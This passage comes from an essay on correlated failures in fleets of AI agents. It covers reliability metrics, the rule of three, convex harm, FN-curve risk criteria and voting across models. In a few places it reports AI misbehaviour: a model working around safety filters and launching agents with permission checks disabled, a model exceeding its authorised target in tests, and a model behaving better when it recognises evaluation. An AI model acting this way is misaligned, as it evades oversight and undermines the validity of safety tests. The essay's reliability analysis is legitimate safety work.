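On the retail tasks, GPT-4o, now an old model, succeeded about 61 percent of the time, and its pass^8 was about 25 percent. If every attempt at every task had the same independent 61 percent chance of success, pass^8 would be 0.61⁸, or 2 percent. The gap is evidence that successes and failures cluster by task, with the model solving some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. Pass^8 is easy to confuse with pass@8. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of how pass^k falls as tasks get longer, mislabels the 25 percent figure as pass@8, which can never be lower than the success rate of a single attempt.

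With k = 2, the comparison gives the correlation within a task directly:

ρ = [pass^2 − (pass^1)²]/[pass^1(1 − pass^1)].

If an agent succeeds 60 percent of the time and two attempts both succeed 48 percent of the time, the correlation ρ between attempts is (0.48 − 0.6²)/(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.5. The same formula works for any context an evaluator can repeat, and needs at least two runs of each.

Neither pass^k nor this correlation shows whether failures cluster in time. Both use only the number of successes on each task, so they would be the same if all the failures had come on one afternoon. Clustering in time can also look like clustering by task. If an evaluator makes all eight attempts at a task within an hour and the server is faulty during that hour, the task will look hard. Spreading the attempts over several days and recording the dates would separate the two kinds of clustering.

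An agent with a higher pass^k can also be more prone to joint failure. Suppose one agent always solves 60 percent of tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 60 percent chance of solving any task on each attempt. The first agent's pass^8 is 60 percent and the second's is 1.7 percent, so anyone ranking agents by pass^8 would choose the first. But if eight copies of an agent receive the same randomly chosen task, all eight fail 40 percent of the time with the first agent and 0.07 percent of the time with the second.

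*SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the average success rate and calls the result ρ. This ratio measures robustness, not failure correlation. An agent with an independent 95 percent chance of success on every task would score 0.90. An agent that always solves half the tasks and has a 50 percent chance on each of the others would score 0.75, although its failures are far more clustered.

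Comparing results on the same tasks under two conditions can show more. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that pass^k doesn't capture how results on the same tasks change between settings, and adds McNemar's test, which compares the number of tasks an agent starts to solve consistently with the number it stops solving consistently. An operator could run this test on results from before and after an update. If the update fixed ten tasks and broke ten others, the average might not move and the test would find no overall change, so the operator should also read the list of broken tasks, since any of them could make the whole fleet fail at once.

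### The Princeton reliability metrics

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University, contains the most detailed recent set of reliability measures. It defines twelve metrics in four groups, drawing on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Group | Metrics | What they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources | Repeated runs of one task |
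| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Accuracy with and without the disturbance |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | The agent's stated confidence and its results |
| Safety | Compliance, harm severity | The agent's actions and a set of rules |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, using 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They dropped the other 24 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them. They found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability and that even the newest models often succeeded on one run of a task and failed on another.

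Outcome consistency is the metric closest to a failure correlation. If a share s of the runs of a task succeed, the task scores (2s − 1)², and the metric is the average over tasks. A task that the agent always fails scores 1, the same as one it always solves. With many runs per task, an average failure rate p and a within-task correlation ρ, the metric approaches

1 − 4p(1 − p)(1 − ρ).

For a given failure rate p, a higher correlation ρ therefore raises the score. When failures are rare, ρ hardly affects the score. If p is 1 in 10,000, for example, the score lies between 0.9996 and 1 for any ρ.

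Rabanser and colleagues reward this kind of consistency because an agent that always fails on the same identifiable tasks is easier to debug and to surround with safeguards than one that fails unpredictably. This reasoning holds only if the operator can find those tasks in advance and keep her agents away from them. Otherwise, if an overnight change gives thousands of copies one of those tasks, they will all fail.

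The test of changed data formats comes closest to simulating a common trigger. The researchers renamed fields and rewrote times such as "14:00:00" as "2:00 PM", much like the accounting update in the earlier example, and most models handled the changes well. But the score is accuracy after the changes divided by accuracy before, capped at 1, so a fall from 80 to 76 percent gives 0.95 whether the new failures are scattered or all come from one change that breaks every task it touches. The fault test has a similar limit because the researchers injected tool faults with a fixed probability of 20 percent, whereas in a real outage a tool may fail for every agent at once.

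The overall score excludes safety so that averaging does not hide rare disasters. But the safety score is also an average. It equals 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity of violations, where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a major one has a severity of 1. An agent with eight minor violations in 100 tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.98, as an agent with two major ones. Even a violation that destroys a payment company's ledger can count for no more than four minor violations.

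None of the twelve metrics measures whether separate instances fail at the same time. Rabanser and colleagues leave correlated failures among agents to future research, noting that standard results on voting assume independent errors. They also exclude uptime because it depends mainly on servers. Their five runs per task would still be enough to calculate a within-task correlation. That figure might overstate the correlation in an ordinary fleet, though, because they turned off random word choice in the models that allowed it. They recommend repeating benchmarks at regular intervals, which would add the missing information about timing.

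### The share of cases in which every model fails

If k models or instances all work on the same set of cases, an evaluator can measure the share of cases on which all k fail. If their failures were independent, this share would equal the product of their separate failure rates. It is the most direct measure of whether backups work, because it shows how often every backup fails.

In *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, Zinner (2026) used it to study the effect of giving models the same bad input. Each of eight "routes" (a particular model on a particular provider's service) had to find and repair an error planted in an arithmetic, logic, data extraction or tool-use problem. In one condition, all eight received the same version of the error, and in the other, each received a version drawn independently from the same pool. The comparison covered 1,677 problems.

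| Outcome | Independent errors | Same error |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of routes that failed | 59.23% | 59.91% |
| Problems on which at least four failed | 69.65% | 68.99% |
| Problems on which all eight failed | 4.59% | 6.98% |

The average failure rate rose by 0.68 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.12 to 1.45, so it may not have changed. The number of problems on which all eight routes failed rose from 77 to 117, an increase of 2.39 points (0.95 to 3.82). Even with independent errors, the eight routes failed together more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, presumably because some problems were hard for every route. With an average failure rate of 59.23 percent, the chance that eight independent routes all fail is at most 1.5 percent.

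The study did not meet its own criteria for a confirmed result. The main analysis weighted every problem equally, although the plan had called for weighting each type of problem equally. Zinner also omitted a check that the plan required before data collection, and the study fails that check in hindsight. The figures in the table come from comparisons made after the main analysis and are not corrected for the number of comparisons.

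The definition of failure was also strict. A route that gave the right final answer still counted as failed if it didn't produce the repair in an exact form. The planned analysis compared how much the share of failing routes varied between problems with how much it would be expected to vary if routes failed independently, much as D does for days. Sharing the error raised this measure by 13 percent for failed repairs, but the interval for wrong final answers included no change. The experiment illustrates well how an average can barely change while joint failures increase, but it is weak evidence about how much shared errors matter in practice.

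### What a clean record can prove

Testers often have no failures to analyse. If n independent trials produce no failures, setting the chance of that result, (1 − p)^n, to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate p that a tester can't rule out with 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If no failures occur in n trials, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the true failure rate at about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be 1 percent. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this at that confidence level from flight records alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

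If a model completes 3 million test runs without a failure, the rule seems to limit its failure rate to one in a million. But suppose the runs are 3,000 repeats of 1,000 contexts, and the correlation between runs in the same context is 0.1. With n runs in total and m in each context, the earlier formula for effective sample size becomes

n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] = 3,000,000/(1 + 2,999 × 0.1) ≈ 10,000.

The rule of three then gives a limit of about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times weaker. For a fleet that carries out a million tasks a day, this raises the limit from one failure a day to 300.

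The formula describes how precisely the runs measure an average, so using it with the rule of three is only an approximation. A simple case shows why the answer is reasonable. Suppose a few contexts contain a trigger that makes the model fail 10 percent of the time, and the model never fails in the others. The correlation is then about 0.1. Three thousand repeats per context are more than enough to expose any trigger, so the tester has in effect checked 1,000 contexts and found no triggers. By the rule of three, up to 3 in 1,000 contexts could still contain one. The model would fail 10 percent of the time in those contexts, so the overall failure rate could be 3 in 10,000. If the failure probability instead varies between contexts according to a beta distribution with the same correlation, the upper limit on the overall rate is about 0.6 in 10,000, which is still nearly 60 times higher than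 one in a million.

More repeats would barely help. With 1,000 contexts and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size can't exceed about 10,000, however many times the tester repeats each context. Ten runs per context, or 10,000 runs in all, give an effective sample size of about 5,300. A tester who can do 3 million runs would learn far more by using a different context for each.

The tester also can't estimate the correlation from runs that all passed, so she has to assume a value or estimate it from problems that do occur, such as milder failures. Testing in different contexts protects her only against triggers that vary between contexts. For a shock that hits the whole fleet, as in the earlier example, the sample size is the number of days. After 30 days without a failure, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the daily chance of such a shock at about one in ten.

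### What developers publish

The headline figures in recent system cards and model announcements are mostly averages. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses. At that rate, 100 million responses could include nearly 10,000 incidents. The reported incidents included working around safety filters and, very rarely, launching other agents with their permission checks turned off. Reporting how many incidents occurred on the worst day, and how many separate tasks they came from, would help readers judge whether they were scattered or clustered.

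Tests built around a suspected trigger are more useful for judging joint failure, even when the result is a single percentage. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built one to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0 percent of the time. How much reassurance Astra's result provides depends on the number of runs and how much the scenarios differed. For example, after 300 independent runs without a violation, as many as 1,000 of 100,000 instances might still misbehave. OpenAI also compares the models' average behaviour in realistic computer tasks, describing Astra as significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions.

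If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, its clean test results also share a common cause. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, internal signs linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a choice it made. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this belief changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader can't apply the rule of three to the audits with much confidence, because if the belief suppresses a failure in every test, a million clean runs are no better evidence about that failure in deployment than a thousand.

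## Why does harm that arrives all at once count for more?

Over ten years, the steady fleet and the sudden fleet both lose 36,500 databases. They may still do different amounts of harm, because the harm from each loss can depend on how many others happen on the same day.

Suppose that 10,000 agents each break something over a year, and that the available staff can repair 50 a day. If the failures come evenly, about 27 arrive each day and none waits longer than a day. Together they cost at most about 10,000 failure-days, where a failure-day is one broken system for one day. If all 10,000 happen on the same day, the staff need 200 days to clear them. The first 50 customers wait one day, the next 50 wait two, and so on, so the total is

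50 × (1 + 2 + ... + 200) = 1,005,000 failure-days,

or about 100 times as much. In general, if n failures arrive together and staff repair c a day, the cost is about n²/(2c) when n is much larger than c. Twice as many failures therefore cost four times as much. With the same staff, the sudden fleet's bad afternoon would take two years to repair and cost 13.3 million database-days, compared with at most 36,500 for the steady fleet over the whole decade.

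This argument assumes that each failure needs its own repair and that the staff can't quickly get much faster. Either assumption can be false. When every failure has the same cause, one engineer may be able to write a program that repairs them all, so 10,000 failures might take little more work than ten. But if staff have to reconstruct each customer's records by hand, a common cause saves them almost no time.

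### Other ways harm outgrows the number of failures

When one system fails, people can often use another. If the ordering agent at one of a town's ten pharmacies breaks down, its customers can go to the other nine. If the agents at all ten break down together, nobody in town can get medicine. Primatech's *Understanding risk tolerance criteria* (2012), a guide for the process industries, similarly says that losing ten pumps at once may cost a plant more than ten replacement pumps, because the plant may be unable to run. This argument applies only if the substitutes also fail or can't serve everyone who needs them.

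Some systems recover from small losses by themselves but not from large ones. An electricity grid normally has enough reserve to survive the sudden loss of its largest generator. If several large generators stop together, others may disconnect to avoid damage, and the blackout spreads. *What failure looks like* applies the same reasoning to a whole society that has come to depend on automation. This reasoning depends on there being a level of loss beyond which society can't recover by itself, and on a joint failure being able to reach it, which is hard to check in advance.

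Simultaneous failures also leave no time to learn. Suppose each failure does damage d, and what engineers learn from each incident prevents damage v later. Then n separate failures do net damage of n(d − v), while n failures in one incident do net damage of nd − v, because engineers learn only one lesson. In practice, the second lesson usually prevents less damage than the first. Learning helps most when many agents share a defect. If one agent a day meets the defect's trigger and a repair takes ten days, about ten fail, but if 10,000 meet it in the same hour, all of them can fail before anyone has read the first report.

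Harm that arrives all at once can also bankrupt whoever has to pay for it. A company that can afford $10 million a year in compensation can cover 10,000 losses of $3,000 each if they come evenly over ten years. If they all come in one year, it owes $30 million and goes bankrupt with $20 million unpaid. The unpaid $20 million moves a loss from the company to its customers, which doesn't by itself add to the total harm. The total rises because some customers can't bear a loss that the company could have spread over several years, and because a bankrupt company stops serving everyone else.

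### Convex harm

The total harm h(n) from n simultaneous failures is convex if each additional failure adds at least as much harm as the one before. The repair queue fits this definition because each customer waits at least as long as the previous one. So does unpaid compensation, which is zero until the company's money runs out and then grows with every claim. A threshold fits only in part. Harm jumps when a failure crosses the threshold but may then level off, since further failures can't destroy what is already gone.

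If harm is convex, correlation raises the expected harm even though the average number of failures stays the same. In the mixture model described earlier, where the daily failure rate Q averages p, let g(q) be the expected harm on a day when the rate is q. If h is convex, g is too, and the average of a convex function is never less than its value at the average:

E[g(Q)] ≥ g(p).

The right side is the expected harm in a fleet with the same average failure rate and independent failures.

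*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) uses this idea to define when one risk is more catastrophic than another. The two risks must have the same expected number of deaths, and the more catastrophic one must give at least as much expected harm for every convex h. By that definition, a fleet described by a mixture is at least as catastrophic as one with independent failures. But the definition can't rank every pair. The common-shock and beta-binomial fleets compared earlier have the same average and variance, so neither is more catastrophic. If society could absorb anything below 40,000 failures in a day, the common-shock fleet would be much worse, because it passes that level far more often.

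### Does a death count for more because others die with it?

All these arguments give extra weight to simultaneous failures because of their consequences. A separate claim is that many deaths at once are worse than the same number in separate events, even when the consequences are otherwise identical. Most research on this claim concerns transport, floods and chemical plants, but the claim would apply equally to agents whose failures could kill.

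Rheinberger and Treich give two examples that point in opposite directions. The American president and vice-president fly separately so that one crash cannot kill both. But the economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1968 that a family of four should fly together if one of four planes has a fatal defect and nobody knows which. If they take separate planes, one is certain to die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 25 percent chance that all four die and a 75 percent chance that none does. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. The right choice depends on what the survivors lose, not on a general rule about simultaneous deaths.

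The same is true of a more extreme comparison, which they take from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. One problem is certain to kill 200 people, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. Sunstein would deal with the second problem first, because losing two-thirds of the American population would harm society much more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. That is a judgement about consequences, since a country that lost two-thirds of its people might never recover.

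Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that avoiding catastrophes can conflict with sharing risk fairly. An example with two people shows why. If they have independent chances p₁ and p₂ of dying, the expected harm is

(p₁ + p₂)h(1) + p₁p₂[h(2) − 2h(1)].

A regulator could make two people's risks of death fairer by changing them from 15 and 5 percent to 10 percent each. The expected number of deaths stays the same, but if the deaths are independent, the chance that both people die rises from 0.75 to 1 percent. If two deaths together are more than twice as bad as one, the fairer arrangement therefore has the higher expected harm. A rule based only on the number of deaths can favour the fairer arrangement only if it gives the second death less weight than the first.

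Rheinberger and Treich describe an experiment by Keller and Sarin in which 53 people faced the same choice on a larger scale. They had to divide a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10 percent chance of dying, while giving all the serum to half the islanders would leave that half with a 5 percent chance and the others with a 15 percent chance. All but one of the participants chose equal doses, although this made the number of deaths slightly more variable.

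*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) points out that Keeney's result assumes people's risks are independent, which limits its relevance to real catastrophes. For a fleet of copies, the conflict he found can disappear. Each customer has the same chance of loss in the steady fleet as in the sudden one, so an operator can reduce the correlation without treating anyone less fairly beforehand. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) distinguishes this from fairness afterwards. A failure that struck every customer would be fair afterwards, because it would single nobody out.

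### What people say they prefer

Surveys provide little evidence that the public wants to give large accidents extra weight. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of choices about lives. In 13, people mostly accepted the more catastrophic option, in three they mostly avoided it, and in three the results were mixed. For example, when researchers asked 222 people about the London Underground, 67 percent thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20 percent thought the single accident was worse.

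One of the three exceptions was *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, a reply to Keeney by Hammerton and colleagues (1982). They asked 118 people whether it was better for one unidentified person in a group of 100 to die for certain or for all 100 to face independent 1 percent risks, and 100 preferred the certain death. But the "catastrophe" they were avoiding was mainly a 26 percent chance of two or more deaths, and when Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people chose the independent risks.

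Wording also affects people's choices. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 72 percent chose a programme certain to save 200 over a gamble. When the same programme was described as one in which 400 would die, 78 percent chose the gamble. All these choices are hypothetical, and people may find it hard to feel the difference between 100 deaths and 1,000. The surveys are therefore a poor basis for deciding how much a death should count, but they do undermine regulators who cite public opinion to justify giving extra weight to deaths that happen all at once.

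In 2002 the British rail industry body Railway Safety valued preventing a death at £3.46 million where an accident could kill several people or the risk was close to intolerable, according to Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament. The Health and Safety Executive's general benchmark at about that time was £1 million. A few years later, Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010), in *Assessment of the Value for Preventing a Fatality (VPF) (T616 Report)*, asked 1,033 people to compare deaths in large and small rail accidents. On average, they valued preventing a death in a multiple-death accident 1.28 times as much as preventing one in a single-death accident when the cause was a signal failure, and 1.12 times as much when it was a tunnel fire. The median answer was that the two were equal.

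Counting coinciding deaths for more also faces a theoretical objection. Rheinberger and Treich show that adding up everyone's welfare, as utilitarians do, gives the same total whether or not deaths coincide. A rule that does distinguish the two cases has to make the value of saving one person depend on what happens to people the decision doesn't affect. A rescuer might then need to know how many strangers had died elsewhere that day before she could say how much one more life was worth. That is a serious drawback for a principle that few people seem to hold. The case for counting consequences is much stronger and doesn't need the principle.

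### Drawing a line between frequency and deaths

Some regulators nevertheless set limits that depend on the number of deaths. They plot an FN curve, which shows how often per year an installation might have an accident that kills N or more people. The curve has to stay below a criterion line of the form

F(N) = C/N^α.

On logarithmic scales, this is a straight line with a slope of −α. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, and with a slope of −2 it must be 100 times rarer. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the Dutch line for hazardous installations as 0.001/N². The table compares it with a line of slope −1 that sets the same limit for ten deaths.

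| Deaths in one accident | Limit with slope −1 | Limit with slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | once in 100,000 years | once in 100,000 years |
| 100 or more | once in 1 million years | once in 10 million years |
| 1,000 or more | once in 10 million years | once in 1 billion years |

For an installation exactly on the line of slope −1, accidents that kill 100 to 1,000 people would account for as many expected deaths as those that kill 10 to 100. On the line of slope −2, the larger accidents would account for a tenth as many as the smaller ones.

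Countries have set very different limits on the risk of accidents that kill many people. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The Dutch limit for such an accident is once in 2.5 million years. The two limits had different purposes, since the Dutch one was a reference value rather than a strict legal norm. HSE based its figure on the industrial installations at Canvey Island, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. It warned that the figure might not be valid for dam bursts or stadium crushes. Applying either limit to AI agents would require a new argument.

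The reason for a steep slope is often unclear. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de omgevingswet*, a guide from the Dutch institute for public safety (NIPV), says that the risk of group deaths can be seen as a measure of social disruption. On that reading, the slope of −2 is a rough allowance for consequences that nobody has estimated separately. An analyst who has already counted the repair queue, the missing substitutes and the bankruptcies would count the same harm twice if she also applied a steep slope.

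Many proposals had made the social cost of an accident proportional to N^α, where N is the number of deaths and α is usually above 1. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) argue that no function of N is adequate, partly because people treat an accident as a signal of future trouble. HSE describes a British case that fits this argument. Four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, and in 1996 the government introduced licensing for providers of adventure activities, although the past risk of death had been low. By the same reasoning, one agent that deliberately disabled its monitor might matter more to the public than 1,000 agents that misfiled documents.

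### Evans and Verlander's objections

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that criterion lines can give unreasonable and inconsistent answers whatever their slope. The result depends only on the point where an installation's curve comes closest to the limit or exceeds it most. Suppose accidents that kill N or more people are limited to 1/N a year. A plant whose only possible accident kills 100 people and happens 0.011 times a year fails the test, with 1.1 expected deaths a year. A plant that stays 1 percent below the line for every size of accident up to 1,000 deaths passes, with about 7.4 expected deaths a year.

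*FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) restates the example that proves the inconsistency. One system kills ten people 0.1 times a year, and another kills 100 people 0.01 times a year. Each is exactly at the limit, which allows accidents that kill N or more people 1/N times a year. A regulator who judges the two together should double the limit to 2/N and find them at the limit again. But their combined frequency of accidents that kill ten or more is 0.11, against a limit of 0.2, and for 100 or more it is 0.01, against a limit of 0.02. The pair therefore reaches only 55 percent of the limit, so an owner who registered them as one system could make both much more dangerous and still comply.

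Evans and Verlander would have regulators minimise expected disutility instead, which is the sum of each possible accident's harm multiplied by its probability. This uses the whole curve, and the totals for two systems add up correctly if their accidents are separate. It also allows convex harm, because h(N) can rise faster than N. But accidents involving AI agents in different companies may not be separate. If ten companies each run 10,000 copies of one model, ten separate assessments will each give a worst case of 10,000 failures. A shock that hits all ten companies is one accident with 100,000 failures, and if harm is convex, it may be much worse than ten separate accidents with 10,000 failures each.

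Some regulators still prefer a firm limit on the worst case. In Flanders, the criterion for the most hazardous sites rules out any accident above a maximum number of casualties, however unlikely. In *Can the theory of risk evaluation and management be applied to land-use*, Schaerlaekens (2025) defends this limit with rules from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher: dismiss unrealistic possibilities, then avoid catastrophes, and only then minimise expected deaths. A firm limit makes sense when a planner can cheaply put homes further from a chemical plant. It works less well for a fleet, because it applies only to realistic shocks, and operators have little evidence about which shocks are realistic.

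### When a disaster leads to reform

Politically, people may learn more from one large incident than from several separate ones, contrary to the assumption in the argument about learning. They may tolerate a steady, low level of harm for decades and then demand new laws after one visible disaster. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission observed that the public seemed to accept much more total harm from many small accidents than from rare severe ones. TU Delft describes Dutch policy on major industrial hazards as strongly driven by incidents. If a disaster prompts a reform that prevents many later deaths, total harm could be lower than if the same number of people had died one at a time.

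However, the reform would have to prevent a great deal of harm to make up for the failure that prompted it. With 50 repairs a day, the sudden fleet's customers would lose 13.3 million database-days even if the reform stopped all later failures. The steady fleet would take more than 3,600 years to do that much harm. The reform could do more good if it also made other fleets safer, but that depends on politicians drawing the right lesson.

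A disaster may not lead to effective reform. Insurance Journal's *Prior Experience Heightens Perceptions of Disaster Risks* (2014) describes a study that used surveys from before and after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident. The researchers advised against predicting large shifts in public opinion after a major accident without considering whether people had paid attention to it and what they already believed. Even when opinion shifts, the new rules may address only the latest trigger. If a fleet fails because of a new date format, lawmakers could require tests of date formats and leave every other shared weakness in place. Reform is also impossible if the disaster has destroyed the institutions that would carry it out.

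Harm that is spread out over time sometimes gets attention too. In the late 1990s, a member of the British public had, on average, about a one in 1.5 million chance per year of dying from a gas fire, explosion or carbon monoxide leak. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) still took firm enforcement action and publicised annual safety checks, because some of the deaths happened in homes where landlords had avoided the cost of a simple check.

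## Can a fleet of agents be made to fail less together?

When harm grows faster than the number of simultaneous failures, an operator can reduce harm by keeping failures from happening together, even if the total number of failures stays the same. She can run several models, vary what the agents read and use, introduce changes gradually, or spread the work over time. She can also limit the damage one agent can do and stop the whole fleet when something goes wrong. Each of these measures has drawbacks and leaves some common cause of failure in place.

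### Splitting the fleet between several models

A fleet of 100,000 instances runs on one model, and each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a shock that makes every instance fail. The operator divides the fleet equally between four models, each with the same daily chance of such a shock. If the shocks are independent, the chance that all four models fail on the same day is

(1/1,000)⁴ = 1 in 1 trillion.

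But a tenth of each model's shocks may be common to all four, perhaps because they come from a tool that every agent uses. There is then a 1 in 10,000 chance of a common shock each day, and each model has a further 9 in 10,000 chance of a shock of its own. All four fail together with probability

1/10,000 + (9,999/10,000) × (9/10,000)⁴ ≈ 1 in 10,000.

This is 100 million times the figure for independent shocks.

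| Arrangement | At least a quarter of the fleet fails | The whole fleet fails |
|---|---|---|
| One model | once in 2.7 years | once in 2.7 years |
| Four models, independent shocks | once in 250 days | once in 2.7 billion years |
| Four models, a tenth of shocks common | once in 270 days | once in 27 years |

The average number of failures is 100 a day in all three rows, because each instance still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Splitting replaces rare failures of the whole fleet with more frequent failures of a quarter of it. That is an improvement only if harm is convex. In the repair queue described earlier, cost rises with the square of the number of failures, so a shock to a quarter of the fleet costs a sixteenth as much. Such shocks are four times as frequent, so the expected cost falls to a quarter. With M models and a share c of common shocks, the expected repair cost, relative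 to one model, is about

c + (1 − c)/M.

If c is 0.1, using four models cuts the cost to 33 percent and using ten cuts it to 19 percent, but it can't fall below 10 percent however many models are used. Two models already reduce the chance of a total failure to about 1 in 10,000 a day. Adding more helps only by making the separate shocks smaller.

Nobody can confirm the one-in-a-trillion figure by observation. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. By the rule of three, this operator would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a joint failure just to show that common shocks are rarer than 1 in 10,000 a day.

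She can learn more by listing what her models share. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) divides this into six parts, including training data, descent from a common base model, training procedure, and the tools and prompts around the model. Switching vendors changes the training procedure and may change the base model. But the new model usually shares much of the old one's training data, and the operator may well connect it to the same tools. This fits the finding that models from different companies often make the same errors on exams.

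A developer who controls the training can further reduce how often its models fail together by training each one on its own independent sample of data. Cohen and colleagues show that if each of t models trained this way has a probability q of getting a particular case wrong, all t get it wrong with probability q^t. For three models and a q of 10 percent, that is 0.1 percent, whereas three models trained on one shared sample could all be wrong nearly 10 percent of the time. With three models, the developer needs three times as much data, or has to train each model on a third of what it has and probably accept lower accuracy.

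### Letting programs outvote one another

An operator can give the same job to several models and accept the majority's answer. This can lower both the average failure rate and the chance of joint failure. Engineers call this N-version programming when it is done with programs that separate teams have written to the same specification. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and names cost as a major obstacle, since N programs cost about N times as much as one. Language models have made extra programs much cheaper.

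*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. The average program failed about 0.07 percent of the million tests, but two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of them. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 127 joint failures.

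Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so drawing on two did not prevent such faults. In one case, more than one student overlooked the same way that three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than it would be if programs failed independently, and they advised against depending on it where failure could endanger lives until there was more evidence.

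Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents had written to the same specification. The researchers formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and had each group vote. On average, a single program failed 387 of the million tests, and a trio failed 131.

Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 tests. Discarding it would have cut the average for single programs to about 173 without any voting. Otherwise, voting either removed every failure or barely helped. No tests failed in 68 percent of trios, and the rest failed about 416 on average and never more than 419. The most common fault was to calculate the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs had this fault, including some in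 each of the three programming languages and some by different agents. If two programs in a trio had it, they outvoted the third.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the expected benefit survives. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems, and the researchers kept those that passed three basic tests. The share of the gain that a vote keeps is

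(success with voting − average success)/(success if independent − average success).

The average program was fully correct 88 percent of the time, and a vote of five raised this to 91 percent. That was 44 percent of the gain expected from independent programs, which implies that independent programs would have reached roughly 95 percent. When all five programs came from one model, the share was only 24 percent. Votes of three did almost as well as votes of five.

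The choice of models mattered more than the number of programs. Votes of five that combined GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair with the least similar failures, kept 69 percent of the gain. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which was correct 98 percent of the time on its own, compared with 97 percent for the most reliable pair.

Nogueira and colleagues calculated the independent result as if all tests of a program were equally hard, so some of the shortfall probably comes from hard tests. Their models were also mostly small or old. But contest problems have clear specifications and one correct behaviour, and the researchers reasonably expect ambiguous real work to be no easier to diversify. Joint failure was more pronounced on inputs at the limits of what a problem allowed, which is a bad sign for fleets because unusual inputs are the kind that might trigger a shock.

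Programs that fail on different inputs may still share a fault. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it. If an operator had chosen these programs because their test failures differed, all of them could still have failed on one new input.

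Voting is harder to apply to agents, because five agents can't each move a customer's database and then compare results. But they can each judge a proposed deletion before it happens. If one action in 100 is irreversible and needs four extra opinions, the operator pays for four more model calls per 100 actions. This is cheap if an opinion costs about as much as an ordinary action. Voting gives little protection, though, if all five judges read the same false record.

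### Varied prompts, tools and checks

Varying the prompts takes almost no extra work, but it had little effect in the programming experiment. Nogueira and colleagues tried a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Five programs written with the same type of prompt kept 42 percent of the possible gain from voting, and five written with a mixture of prompts kept 44 percent.

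These prompts changed how the model approached a problem but gave it no new information. In Anthropic's replay experiments, by contrast, a single well-placed reminder changed what most copies did. An operator who has found a useful reminder should give it to every agent. Varying the instructions mainly protects her against a harmful instruction she hasn't noticed, such as the word limit that made Claude Code worse at programming. But it also gives her more versions to test, and some customers may get worse answers than others.

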